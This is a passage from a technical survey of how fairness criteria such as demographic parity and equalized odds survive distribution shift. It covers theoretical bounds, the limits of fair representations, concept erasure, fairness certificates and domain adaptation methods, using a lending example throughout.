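Here β is the group's approval rate in the source. For each possible application, w is its frequency among the group's target applicants divided by its frequency among the group's source applicants. The target approval rate is the source average of w times the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal). Since w averages 1 over the source, the change in the approval rate equals the covariance between w and the decision. In absolute value, a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, and the decision's standard deviation is √(β(1 − β)). For a given standard deviation of w, the bound is therefore largest for groups with approval rates near one half.

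Suppose the lender expands into farming country, where more of group 1 has an irregular income. Group 0's applicants do not change, and the original classifier treats group 1 as follows.

| Income in group 1 | Share in source | Share in target | Repay | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 50% | 20% | 40% | 90% | 33% |
| Irregular | 50% | 80% | 20% | 60% | 10% |

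The ratio w is 0.4 for regular incomes and 1.6 for irregular ones, so its standard deviation is 0.6 and c is 0.29. The bound on the target gap is 0.18 + 0.29 = 0.47. The actual gap is 0.29, because the lender's approval rate for group 1 falls from 38% to 27%. The bound would be exact only if the decision depended on w alone.

This shift also breaks equalized odds. More of group 1's repayers now have irregular incomes, which the classifier handles less well. The group's true positive rate falls from 0.80 to 0.70 and its false positive rate from 0.20 to 0.14, while group 0's rates stay the same. For true positive rates, Chen and colleagues find each group's highest and lowest possible values within the permitted shift, and take the largest difference between the groups. This calculation requires knowing the chance of repayment for each kind of application. The lender can learn that chance from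 source labels, but it is guaranteed to apply in the target only under covariate shift.

Their bound for demographic parity, by contrast, doesn't use labels, so it holds whether or not the relation between inputs and labels changes. However, a lender with enough target applications to estimate w could count its approvals instead, so the bound is useful mainly for planning.

FRG, a method from Luo and colleagues, guarantees demographic parity without assumptions about labels. They conclude that the guarantee covers concept drift and label shift, but not shifts in features or groups. They are right about concept drift, such as a new law that makes it cheap to default. The same people apply and the lender approves the same ones, so demographic parity still holds, though equalized odds may not. But they are wrong about label shift as defined here, because a change in base rates also changes the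 mix of applications, which the guarantee does not cover, as in the earlier example of the adjusted classifier.

Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on income predictions for about 1.6 million US census records, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They moved classifiers from one state to another, and from 2014 to 2018 within a state. States differed mainly in inputs such as race and working hours, so they used the covariate shift bound for moves between states. Over time, the label changed most, so they used the label shift bound there. The bound for changes over time was too high but of the right order of magnitude. Between states, the bound on the demographic parity gap was useful only for some approval thresholds. Adding the two bounds for a shift that combines both kinds requires knowing the intermediate distribution between the two shifts.

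*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) instead limits the shift in Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The total variation distance is at most √2 times as large. If the Hellinger distance within each group is 0.1, each group's approval rate can therefore change by at most 0.14, but the gap between two groups' rates can still widen by as much as 0.28.

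### How far each group's repayers and defaulters move

Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, do not assume that anything stays fixed. They divide each domain into four cells, one for each combination of group and label, and measure how far each cell moves. Since they define equal opportunity as equal false positive rates, only the two cells of defaulters matter for it:

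target gap ≤ source gap + ½ d₀ + ½ d₁ + sampling term + λ₀ + λ₁.

- d₀ is the divergence between group 0's defaulters in the source and in the target, and d₁ is the same for group 1. This is the same divergence as in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.
- The sampling term allows for estimating the divergences from m people per cell. It is 8√((2v log 2m + log(2/δ))/m), where δ is the chance that the bound fails. The VC dimension v measures how flexible the class of classifiers is, as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.
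- λ₀ and λ₁ are the errors of the best joint classifier on each group's defaulters, added over the two domains.

The λ terms disappear if the class includes a classifier that refuses everyone, since it makes no mistakes on defaulters.

The bound for equalized odds has four divergences, four λ terms and twice the sampling term. These λ terms are unnecessary too. Each cell contains only one label, so the proof can use a classifier that approves everyone as the comparison for repayers and one that refuses everyone for defaulters. A group's true or false positive rate then changes by at most half the divergence of the relevant cell. Schumann and colleagues conclude that some classifier has to perform well in all four cells, which refusing everyone does not achieve, but this proof doesn't need such a classifier. When only base rates change, all four divergences are zero and equalized odds carries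 over exactly, as before.

This bound gives each group's divergence a weight of ½ whatever the group's size, because the parity gap compares the two groups' rates directly, so a small minority counts as much as the majority. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, which pools everyone, a change confined to a tenth of the population can alter the difference between the domains by only about a tenth as much as the same change across everyone.

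Schumann and colleagues illustrated this with points in a plane. In the source, positives lay above negatives in both groups, with 900 samples in the majority and 100 in the minority. They trained linear classifiers on the source, then moved only the minority's points in the target. When the minority's positives and negatives changed places, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100%, while the majority's stayed near 0%. If the minority is also a tenth of the target, a classifier that misclassifies almost all of it still has an overall accuracy of about 90%.

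The bound was close to the observed gap when the minority group's negatives had shifted little between source and target. But the plotted bound excludes the sampling term because it is small for large samples and simple classifiers. For a linear classifier on two features (v = 3), with 1,000 people per cell and 95% confidence, the term is about 1.8, even though no gap can exceed 1. Reducing the term below 0.1 takes about 560,000 people per cell.

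The bounds that the divergences give can also be loose. In the farming example, the share of group 1's defaulters with irregular incomes rises from 57% to 84%. A classifier that detects irregular incomes picks up this difference, so half the divergence is at least 0.27, but the actual gap in false positive rates is 0.06.

More seriously, the lender cannot measure the divergences without target labels, because it cannot tell who the target's defaulters are. Schumann and colleagues assume a small labelled sample from the target and turn the terms of the bound into a training objective. Without such a sample, the lender can measure only the source gap and has to rely on an assumption about the cells.

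### Conditions on what causes the shift

Such an assumption can come from knowing why the domains differ. In *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021) draw a causal graph with an extra variable for the domain and arrows from it to whatever the change of domain directly affects. They look for a subset of the inputs, S, such that a classifier using only S stays accurate and fair. For accuracy, the probability of each label given S must be the same in both domains, and each parity criterion adds its own condition.

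| Criterion | What must be the same in both domains |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | distribution of S within each group |
| Equalized odds | distribution of S within each group and label class |
| Equal true positive rates | distribution of S among each group's positives |
| Equal false positive rates | distribution of S among each group's negatives |

Only the condition for demographic parity is testable without target labels. The others are as reliable as the graph.

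One of their examples is a model that predicts flu from exposure risk, age group and body temperature. Sites differ in their mix of ages and in how well they measure temperature. In simulations, a model with all three inputs lost accuracy as the sites grew more different. Leaving out temperature kept accuracy stable but worsened violations of equalized odds between age groups. Adding an equalized odds constraint on the source data reduced the violations in the target as well, with little loss of accuracy. When the sites differed only slightly, however, leaving out temperature lowered accuracy unnecessarily.

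They also predicted acute kidney injury for about 24,000 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of critical care records, and compared women with men. They removed half of the women from the source and deleted a blood test for half of the target patients. For a model that did not use this test, an equalized odds constraint cut the violation in the target by 47% and reduced the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure of accuracy suited to rare outcomes, by 0.8%. But Singh and colleagues created both shifts themselves, and they acknowledge that deleting test results mixes domain adaptation with the separate problem of handling missing data.

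Together, the conditions for accuracy and equalized odds are very strict. Suppose S includes the group. If the chance of each label given S and the distribution of S within each group and label class both stay the same, then by Bayes' rule each group's base rate must also stay the same. The theory therefore does not cover the rise from 0.3 to 0.5 in group 1, or shifts in the direct causes of the label more generally. It covers only changes in the groups' shares of the population or in inputs that the classifier does not use. A lender that wants to know only whether equalized odds will hold in the target can drop the condition for accuracy, and base rates may then change freely.

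### A different mix of groups

If only the groups' shares of the population change, every parity gap stays the same, because the gaps compare rates computed separately for each group. The overall approval rate does change. When a share π of applicants belongs to group 1, the lender's original classifier approves 0.56 − 0.18π of all applicants, where 0.18 is the demographic parity gap. It approves 54% of applicants if group 1 makes up a tenth of them and 47% if group 1 makes up half.

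*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* defines fairness by this relationship. A classifier is fair if its overall positive prediction rate hardly changes when the mix of groups does. The parity gap is then a Lipschitz constant, the most that this rate can change per unit change in the mix. Equal opportunity fits the same pattern, with the overall true positive rate replacing the positive prediction rate and the groups' shares among repayers replacing their shares among applicants.

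The theory so far restates the familiar gaps, but it adds a guarantee about the level of the overall rate as well as its slope. The method trains 30 logistic regressions on data reweighted to different group shares, then averages them, sometimes with a few other predictors, so that the overall rate stays near a chosen value t. Suppose group 1's share could be anything from 10% to 90%, and the rate's typical (root mean square) distance from t over that range is at most 0.02. Then, apart from sampling error, the rate is within 0.055 of t everywhere in the range, and the lender does not need to know the target's mix in advance.

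In a test with race as the sensitive attribute, models trained on Californian census data made predictions for 11 other states. The new method's rate of positive predictions stayed closest to t in every state. With two standard fairness methods, the rate fell as the share of White residents rose. The new method's rate still varied slightly, because states differ in more than their racial mix. On Adult, the new method lost more accuracy than the other methods when the demographic parity gap had to be small. A stable overall rate is not always desirable. If the new market has more people who would repay, keeping the approval rate at t means refusing some of them.

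Parity gaps can still change if the mix of some other attribute shifts, for example if the lender compares women with men and its applicants become younger. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a safeguard by Giguere and colleagues for cases where the target's population shares are known, at least to within a range. They train a fair model on one part of the data and use the other part to calculate a high-confidence upper limit on its unfairness in the target. If the limit is too high, they release no model.

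### Which criterion survives which shift?

The table covers the case where a criterion holds exactly in the source and the lender does not retrain the classifier. In the first column, only the groups' sizes change. Each of the other columns describes what changes within every group.

| Criterion | Group shares change | Covariate shift: inputs change, chance of each label given the input does not | Base rates change, inputs within each label class do not | Labels change, inputs do not |
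|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | preserved | only if both approval rates change equally | only if change in base rate × (TPR − FPR) is equal in both groups | preserved |
| Equalized odds | preserved | if the features used keep their distribution within each label class | preserved | no guarantee |
| Equal opportunity | preserved | as for equalized odds, but in one label class only | preserved | no guarantee |
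| Accuracy parity | preserved | no guarantee | if FPR = FNR in each group | no guarantee |
| Predictive rate parity | preserved | if everyone with the same prediction has the same chance of a positive label | only if the odds of a positive label change by the same factor in both groups | no guarantee |

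## Can a representation guarantee fairness for every later use?

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no representation can guarantee fairness for every later use once the population or the task can change. Such a guarantee is appealing partly because fairness would need to be ensured only once. A credit bureau could encode its files and sell the features to lenders, employers and insurers, and any classifier a buyer trained on them would meet the parity criterion, even if the buyer wanted to discriminate. Zemel and colleagues expressed this hope in 2013, and LAFTR's theorem seems to support it, since the best adversary's score limits the gap of every classifier on the features.

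### What no representation can promise

Suppose the bureau's features consist of one bit, whether a person owns a home, and 40% of each group are owners. Every classifier that uses only that bit satisfies demographic parity. A buyer then opens a branch where all applicants from group 0 own homes and all applicants from group 1 rent. If the branch approves only homeowners, the demographic parity gap is 1, because it accepts everyone from group 0 and no one from group 1.

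In general, any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer approves some people in one group and refuses some in the other. A population made up of only those people has the largest possible gap in approval rates. So only a representation with the same value for everybody is safe, and it would be useless for prediction.

Fairness can be lost in a later use when the mix of applicants within each group changes. A change in the groups' sizes alone leaves every parity gap as it was, so Lechner and colleagues use a poor example when they describe a bank branch with 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other, where the training data had 10,000 and 20,000.

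Equalized odds can hold for one use and fail for another even when the applicants stay the same. Suppose each group has 100 people, 50 of them with a degree, and the features record only whether a person has a degree. A lender and an employer both buy these features, and for each buyer, half of each group has the positive label.

| | Positives with a degree, group 0 | Positives with a degree, group 1 | True positive rates if graduates are chosen | False positive rates |
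|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender (who repays) | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Employer (who does the job well) | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.6 |

The lender meets equalized odds and the employer misses it by a wide margin. The bureau could not have known this without the employer's labels. Lechner and colleagues keep the labeling rule fixed in their proof and change who applies, but the argument is shorter if we can choose the labels freely. For any classifier that approves some people in group 0 and refuses some in group 1, we can assign positive labels to exactly those people. The true positive rate is then 1 in group 0 and 0 in group 1.

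Lechner and colleagues prove that even if the bureau knows both tasks in advance, no representation can allow perfect predictions for both tasks and also guarantee equalized odds for both when the base rates differ in at least one task.

Suppose the lender's two groups have 1,000 people each, with base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, and a second label records whether someone will renew an insurance policy. In both groups, half of the repayers and a fifth of the defaulters renew. The features contain both labels. A buyer who uses the renewal label to predict repayment satisfies equalized odds, since both groups have a true positive rate of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.2. A buyer who uses the repayment label to predict renewal violates equalized odds, because the true positive rate is 79% in group 0 (300 of the 380 people who renew) and 52% in group 1 (150 of 290).

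This is the same conflict as in the COMPAS debate, because swapping the label and the prediction turns equalized odds into predictive rate parity. Lechner and colleagues overlook one exception, a second task whose label is the exact reverse of the first task's label. The exception is harmless because the two tasks are equivalent, as with predicting default and predicting repayment.

The theorem also assumes perfect accuracy on both tasks. A representation that predicts both labels badly can be fair for both, and Lechner and colleagues leave the trade-off between accuracy and fairness across tasks to future work. LAFTR's features reduced the gaps on ten new medical labels but did not close them, which is about what one would expect.

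A representation can't guarantee predictive rate parity, even for one known task, unless the groups have equal base rates. A buyer can always approve everyone, and then the share of approved people in each group who repay equals that group's base rate.

There is one more result, about combining features, which I think deserves more attention from anyone selling them.

 

Suppose two credit bureaus each sell lenders one bit about each applicant, and each bit is 1 for half of the repayers and half of the defaulters in both groups. A classifier that uses either bit alone satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds. But if the two bits always agree for group 0 and always differ for group 1, a lender that buys both can approve all of group 0 and none of group 1. A fairness guarantee therefore covers only classifiers that use the released features and nothing else.

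These are worst cases and don't contradict the earlier positive results, which, as Lechner and colleagues point out, assume that the designer has data from the population on which fairness will be judged. *Fair Representation* (2021) interprets the theorems more optimistically, arguing that a representation can exactly satisfy seven parity criteria whenever the known conflicts between criteria do not apply, and approximately satisfy them otherwise. When base rates are as far apart as the lender's, approximate satisfaction can still leave a large gap.

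### Fresh classifiers against finished encoders

Even when nothing changes, the guarantee requires the best possible adversary, but training uses a limited one. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed how much this matters in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained encoders on about 160,000 tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age. The race labels were estimated from the author's location and wording. They balanced the data so that random guessing would be right half the time.

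During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%, which looks like success. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its features, using the same architecture and data as the adversary.

| Task, attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training (%) | With adversarial training (%) | Demographic parity gap of that attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
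| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 0.12 |
| Mentions, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 0.26 |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 0.17 |
| Mentions, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 0.15 |

The last column is calculated from the accuracy. When the groups are equally large, an attacker that is right 63.1% of the time gives one group a positive output 26 percentage points more often than the other. A buyer who wanted to discriminate could produce a gap at least that large.

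Overfitting does not explain the result, because an attacker could also recover the attributes from the encoder's own training data. On new tweets, the attacker's accuracy for race in the sentiment task rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. Larger adversaries helped only in some settings. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the main task. The method probably fails because the encoder is trained only against the current version of the adversary, whereas the attacker can be trained on features that no longer change.

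An attacker more powerful than the classifiers used in training can recover much more sensitive information. In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) attacked three adversarially trained encoders on the Adult dataset. For one of them, MaxEnt-ARL, classifiers of the kind used in training predicted sex with 50.0% accuracy, which is chance. After a simple preprocessing step, an attacker reached 85.2%.

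Recent work on language models mostly edits the features a model produces and leaves the model itself unchanged, an approach called concept erasure. Linear methods can guarantee that no linear classifier recovers the attribute, but nonlinear classifiers often still can. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes preventing nonlinear recovery as largely an open problem. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested how well race or gender could still be predicted from BERT's features after earlier methods had edited them. They trained several nonlinear classifiers and used the most accurate. Across three datasets, its accuracy was 8 to 14 percentage points above chance even after the best earlier method had been applied.

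Obliviator edits the features in small steps. Each step lowers a kernel measure of dependence on the attribute, which is zero only under independence, and tries to preserve other information. It brought attackers' accuracy at predicting the attribute close to chance, but also removed useful information. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) report in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that when accuracy for gender was about 56%, near chance on this dataset of biographies, Obliviator's features predicted a person's profession with only 56% to 61% accuracy, compared with about 74% for their own method. Their method trains a decoder to rebuild the original features from the edited ones plus the attribute. Because the decoder already receives the attribute, the encoder doesn't need to store it, and training rewards it for storing everything else.

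On features from a small LLaMA model, profession accuracy was higher, at about 81%, but a classifier could still predict gender correctly 63% of the time. If that classifier is equally accurate for women and men, its demographic parity gap is 0.26, the same as in the worst row of the 2018 table. The newer methods have improved the trade-off, but an outside check is still needed.

Simai and colleagues state that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee". They prove that perfect reconstruction and perfect independence together remove the attribute and nothing else. But the proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute, an assumption that fails if women and men work in different professions. The proof also describes an ideal encoder, which training may not reach.

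### Certificates for any later classifier

A certificate replaces the trained adversary with a calculation of what the best possible adversary could achieve. For each value of Z, the best adversary guesses the group in which that value is more common. The calculation therefore requires the frequency of each value in each group. These frequencies are intractable to compute for an ordinary neural encoder.

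Balunović and colleagues solve this with normalizing flows, networks made of reversible steps that stretch or squeeze the data by a known amount. Their method, FNF, uses a separate flow for each group and trains the two to produce similar distributions. Because the flows are reversible, each feature value comes from exactly one input in each group, and its density in that group is the input's density divided by the stretching factor. Sampling then gives an estimate of the total variation distance between the two distributions, with a margin of error. No later classifier can have a demographic parity gap above that distance.

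For categorical data, FNF pairs inputs by how common they are within each group. Suppose three kinds of loan application make up 50%, 30% and 20% of group 0, and 20%, 50% and 30% of group 1. The encoder gives the most common kind in each group one value, the second most common another, and the third most common a third, so the encoded values have the same distribution in both groups. But the most common kind may come mostly from people who repay in group 0 and mostly from people who default in group 1. FNF can therefore also pair inputs separately within each predicted label, which keeps more accuracy but gives up some parity.

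On Adult, FNF's accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 86.1% for LAFTR. Its certificate set an upper bound of 61.1% on how accurately any attacker could identify sex, and a trained attacker reached 59.6%. On Heritage Health, FNF cut the demographic parity gap from 0.39 to 0.08 and lost 3.9% in accuracy. Accuracy fell much more on a crime dataset, from 85% to 69%, when FNF reduced the distance between groups from 1.00 to 0.23.

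FNF's weak point is that it has to estimate the density of the inputs. Balunović and colleagues prove that if each group's estimate is within ε/2 of the true density in total variation distance, the certificate is off by at most ε. They concede that ε is often impossible to compute. FNF also has to know each person's group to choose the right encoder, so it can't be used where that information is missing or off limits.

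*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) avoids density estimation by allowing only a limited number of feature values. A decision tree sorts people into cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation, so we can find the best adversary by counting. Suppose the lender's tree has three cells.

| Cell | Group 0 | Group 1, source | Group 1, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
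| 2 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 50% |

In the source, the most discriminatory classifier approves only cell 1, and its gap is 0.10. In practice, the counts come from samples, so FARE adds a margin for the groups' overall shares, their shares within each cell, and the average over cells. The resulting certificate holds with 95% confidence for any data distribution and any classifier the buyer trains.

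FARE's best accuracy was at most 1.5 percentage points below that of a model with no fairness constraint. A bigger drawback is that its certificate is loose. For one representation of the Heritage Health data, a standard classifier had a gap of 0.262, while the certificate was 0.391. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers on the same features, and trained half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had larger gaps than the standard classifier, but all stayed below the certificate.

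More cells preserve more information but leave fewer people to count in each. In one series of runs, increasing the number of cells from 3 to 50 raised accuracy from 78.6% to 81.2% and lowered the measured gap from 0.081 to 0.058, but the certificate rose from 0.138 to 0.303. When representations were reused to predict five other medical conditions, the measured gaps were at most 0.20 but the certificates ranged from 0.48 to 0.73, and the highest, though valid, would reassure few regulators.

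FRG, a method from Luo and colleagues that tests each finished encoder with a fresh adversary, gives tighter limits than FARE. They found that FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the gap a user wanted to allow. But FRG's guarantee assumes that its adversary is the best possible, an assumption FARE's looser certificates don't need. Training the adversary on a frozen encoder avoids the problem of changing features, but a more powerful attacker might still find something the adversary missed.

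### When the population changes

Neither certificate carries over automatically to a new population. In the table above, the largest possible gap rises from 0.10 to 0.30 when group 1's applicants move from cell 1 to cell 3. Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on Californian census data from 2015, tested it on data from 2016, and saw some degradation even with this mild shift.

When the input distributions shift, the largest possible gap grows by at most the sum of the two groups' total variation distances. This follows from Balunović and colleagues' argument about estimation error, with the target population in place of the true density. In the example, group 1 moves by 0.20 and group 0 does not move, so the limit is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, which equals the new gap. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* includes a bounded shift in its certificate, but it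 covers the loss of one trained model rather than every later classifier.

As with a single classifier, label shift within each group can invalidate a certificate for demographic parity but not one for equalized odds. FARE can also certify equalized odds by counting separately within each label class.

A lender can also recompute the certificate for a new market. FARE's demographic parity certificate requires only a sample of target applicants and their groups, and the whole method runs in seconds on the Californian data. An equalized odds certificate also requires knowing who repaid, so the lender may have to wait years for a valid one.

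## How do methods carry parity to a target domain they have data from?

A lender with data from its new market can retrain its classifier on that data rather than rely on parity carrying over. Its options depend mostly on whether it knows which target applicants repaid. If it has even a few repayment records from each group, it can estimate the groups' true and false positive rates in the target directly, though imprecisely. A lender that has only applications and group membership can compare approval rates between groups, but it must assume something about how the domains differ to make any claim about equalized odds.

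### With a few target labels

Schumann and colleagues assume a large labelled source dataset and a small labelled sample from the target, with group membership known in both. They turn their bound on the parity gap in the target domain into a training objective. They define parity as equal false positive rates across groups, so only people with the negative label count towards it.

1. An encoder and a label classifier learn to predict labels in both domains.
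2. A "fairness head", which is an adversary, tries to predict the group of each source negative.
3. Two "transfer heads", also adversaries, try to predict the domain, one among group 0's negatives and one among group 1's.
4. The encoder moves so as to lower the label loss and make all three adversaries fail.

If strong enough adversaries fail, negative examples have the same feature distribution in every combination of group and domain. Any classifier on those features then has equal false positive rates across groups in the target domain. A separate transfer head for each group matters because a single head could miss opposite changes in the two groups.

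Schumann and colleagues ran a simpler version because they found adversarial training less stable. It replaces the adversaries with the kernel distance MMD, applied to the model's predictions. A single transfer head compares all source negatives with all target negatives, using equal numbers from each group. Their full model adds a fairness head for the target, which solves the problem of opposite changes. If predictions match between groups within each domain and match between domains overall, they match across all four combinations of group and domain. But a penalty on predictions does not guarantee parity for a new classifier trained on the same features.

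The table shows the smallest gap in false positive rates that each arrangement reached as the weights on the heads varied, averaged over 30 runs. The source sample had 1,000 people per group.

| Dataset, source to target | Target sample per group | Fairness head on source only | On target only | On both | On both, plus transfer head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race to sex | 50 | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
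| Adult, race to sex | 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| Adult, sex to race | 50 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| Adult, sex to race | 100 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| Adult, sex to race | 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| COMPAS, race to sex | 50 | 0.040 | 0.070 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| COMPAS, race to sex | 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.018 |

The transfer head helped most when target data were scarce. On Adult, its advantage disappeared at 1,000 people per group, but on COMPAS it persisted. The results are noisy, however, as the gap of 0.061 has a standard deviation of 0.054 across runs. With 100 people per group in the transfer from sex to race, the full model did no better than a single fairness head.

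A lender would also struggle to find the best weights. If it had 50 defaulters from each group and a false positive rate of about 0.1, its estimate of the gap would have a standard error of 0.06, too large to distinguish a gap of 0.008 from one of 0.035.

The more important limitation is that the "domains" here are sensitive attributes within one dataset. In the first row, the source compares white and non-white people, and the target compares women and men in the same census. This is useful evidence for a lender that knows every applicant's race and the sex of only a hundred, but it is little evidence about a new market with different applicants.

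### Spreading labels by self-training

*Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022) uses only inputs and group membership from the target in training, without target labels. Its method spreads labels from the source to the target. A photograph and a slightly rotated copy show the same person, so a model should make the same prediction for both. If a chain of such small changes connects a source photograph to a target photograph, a model that makes the same prediction along the chain gives the target photograph the source photograph's label.

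This can create a parity gap if the chains break for only one group. For example, if predictions are stable for photographs of white people but not of Black people, the correct labels reach only the first group. An and colleagues therefore try to make predictions similarly stable across all four combinations of group and label. That should make accuracy similar too, and equalized odds holds when the two groups have equal accuracy for each label.

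Their theorem starts from a "teacher" classifier that is wrong on fewer than a third of the inputs in every cell. It also assumes that small changes connect each cell well. The inputs reachable from any small part of a cell must make up at least c times as much of the cell, where c is above 3. (The theorem also caps c at 1 divided by the teacher's highest error.) Then

equalized odds gap ≤ 2/(c − 1) × (γ + μ + cR).

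- The gap is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.
- γ is the largest difference in the teacher's error between any two cells.
- μ is the largest share of a cell on which the new model may disagree with the teacher.
- R is the share of inputs whose prediction some small change can alter, in the cell where this share is highest.

With c = 5, γ = μ = 0.05 and R = 0.02, the gap is at most 0.10. Equal stability across the four cells is not enough, because the bound depends on the worst cell and is loose if all four are equally unstable.

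The bound also covers an even mixture of source and target, although An and colleagues present it as a guarantee for both domains. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in a mixture, so the target's gap can be larger than the mixture's. A lender can still calculate a limit for the target alone by doubling the mixture's gap and adding the source gap. If the source gap is 0.02, the target's limit in the example is 0.22 rather than 0.10.

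In practice, the model acts as its own teacher:

1. At the start of each pass through the data, the current model becomes the teacher.
2. The model trains on the labelled source with LAFTR, whose adversary discourages unequal odds.
3. The teacher labels the source and target inputs, and training uses only the labels it is confident about.
4. The model learns to give the teacher's label to an altered copy of each input. Each cell's weight in this loss is inversely proportional to its number of confident labels.

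If the four cells have 400, 400, 100 and 100 confident labels, their weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. Steps 3 and 4 adapt FixMatch, an earlier method that averages over all examples and therefore lets large, easy cells dominate.

An and colleagues compared types of shift using computer-generated images of objects. The label was shape (cube or cylinder), the sensitive attribute was color, and size was a nuisance variable.

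| Shift | What changed | LAFTR trained on the source only | With weighted self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation, size | small objects common in source, large ones in target | stayed accurate and fair | accurate and fair |
| Subpopulation, color and shape | link between color and shape reversed | stayed accurate and fair | accurate and fair |
| Domain | source had only the two smallest of eight sizes | failed | accurate and fair |
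| Hybrid | both of the last two changes | failed | accurate and fair |

In the second row, base rates change within groups, and equalized odds carries over anyway. In the domain shift, adding a domain adversary to LAFTR improved neither accuracy nor fairness. This test suits the method well because cropping and padding an image changes an object's apparent size, which is what differed between the domains.

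A harder test used a model that classifies faces as male or female. The source domain was one photo collection, UTKFace, and the target was another, FairFace. The groups were white and Black people.

| Method | Target accuracy (%) | Equalized odds gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LAFTR, source only | 74.4 | 9.8 |
| LAFTR with domain adversary | 74.3 | 8.3 |
| LAFTR with FixMatch | 83.9 | 9.3 |
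| LAFTR with weighted self-training | 85.5 | 5.7 |
| CFair with domain adversary | 74.6 | 5.3 |
| CFair with weighted self-training | 84.5 | 5.4 |

Self-training produces most of the gain in accuracy, and the weights produce most of the gain in parity. When An and colleagues gave every cell the same weight, the gap rose from 5.7 to 7.7 points. CFair with a domain adversary had an equally small gap, but its accuracy was ten points lower.

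The gain in parity disappeared when the set-up changed. With less labelled source data and all non-white people in one group, weighted self-training with LAFTR had a gap of 7.0 points, compared with 6.6 for FixMatch and 6.1 for an ordinary network trained only on the source. Its variance in accuracy across the four cells was still three quarters lower than FixMatch's. Since the gaps between races had not shrunk, most of that improvement must have come from more even accuracy between women and men, the label classes here.

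An and colleagues also used labelled target data to choose among versions of each adapted model, which a lender without target labels could not do. It is also not obvious how to alter a loan file without changing the applicant's chance of repaying. For census data, An and colleagues randomly changed features such as age and place of birth but left occupation unchanged. Models moved from California to other states became fairer in most of them, but only slightly more accurate.

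### Aligning domains and groups without labels

Stan and Rostami (2023), in *Preserving Fairness in AI under Domain Shift*, require the same target data but align the feature distributions directly.

1. The encoder and classifier learn to predict the source labels.
2. An adversary learns to predict the group from source features.
3. The encoder moves so as to make that adversary fail.
4. The encoder moves so as to bring the source and target features closer together.
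5. Steps 2 and 3 repeat on the target data.

Step 4 uses the sliced Wasserstein distance, which is practical for features with many dimensions. It projects the features onto random directions, computes the Wasserstein distance along each one, and averages the results.

The adversary never receives the label, so the criterion is demographic parity. If every step succeeds, the features match across all four combinations of domain and group, which forces some error when base rates differ. In one of Stan and Rostami's tests on Adult, the source is white people with more than 12 years of education, 47% of whom have high incomes. The target is non-white people with less than 12 years, 9% of whom have high incomes. If the features matched perfectly, the source and target errors would sum to at least 0.38.

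They split each of three datasets this way three times, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Dataset, basis of the split | Balanced accuracy, source only | Demographic parity gap, source only | Balanced accuracy, adapted | Demographic parity gap, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race and education | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
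| Adult, race and age | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Adult, age and education | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS, age and prior offences | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| COMPAS, race, age and priors | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| COMPAS, race, age, priors and charge | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| German credit, employment | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| German credit, history and employment (first split) | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
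| German credit, history and employment (second split) | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

The adapted model had a gap of at most 0.02 in seven of the nine splits, but a classifier that has learned almost nothing can easily reach parity. In the third row, the model's true positive rate was only about 0.04 above its false positive rate. In the sixth row, it predicted positive for everyone of one sex and nobody of the other, which Stan and Rostami attribute to the small amount of data.

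Demographic parity did not produce equal opportunity. In the second row, the gap in true positive rates was 0.19, though that estimate is based on only about 20 women with high incomes.

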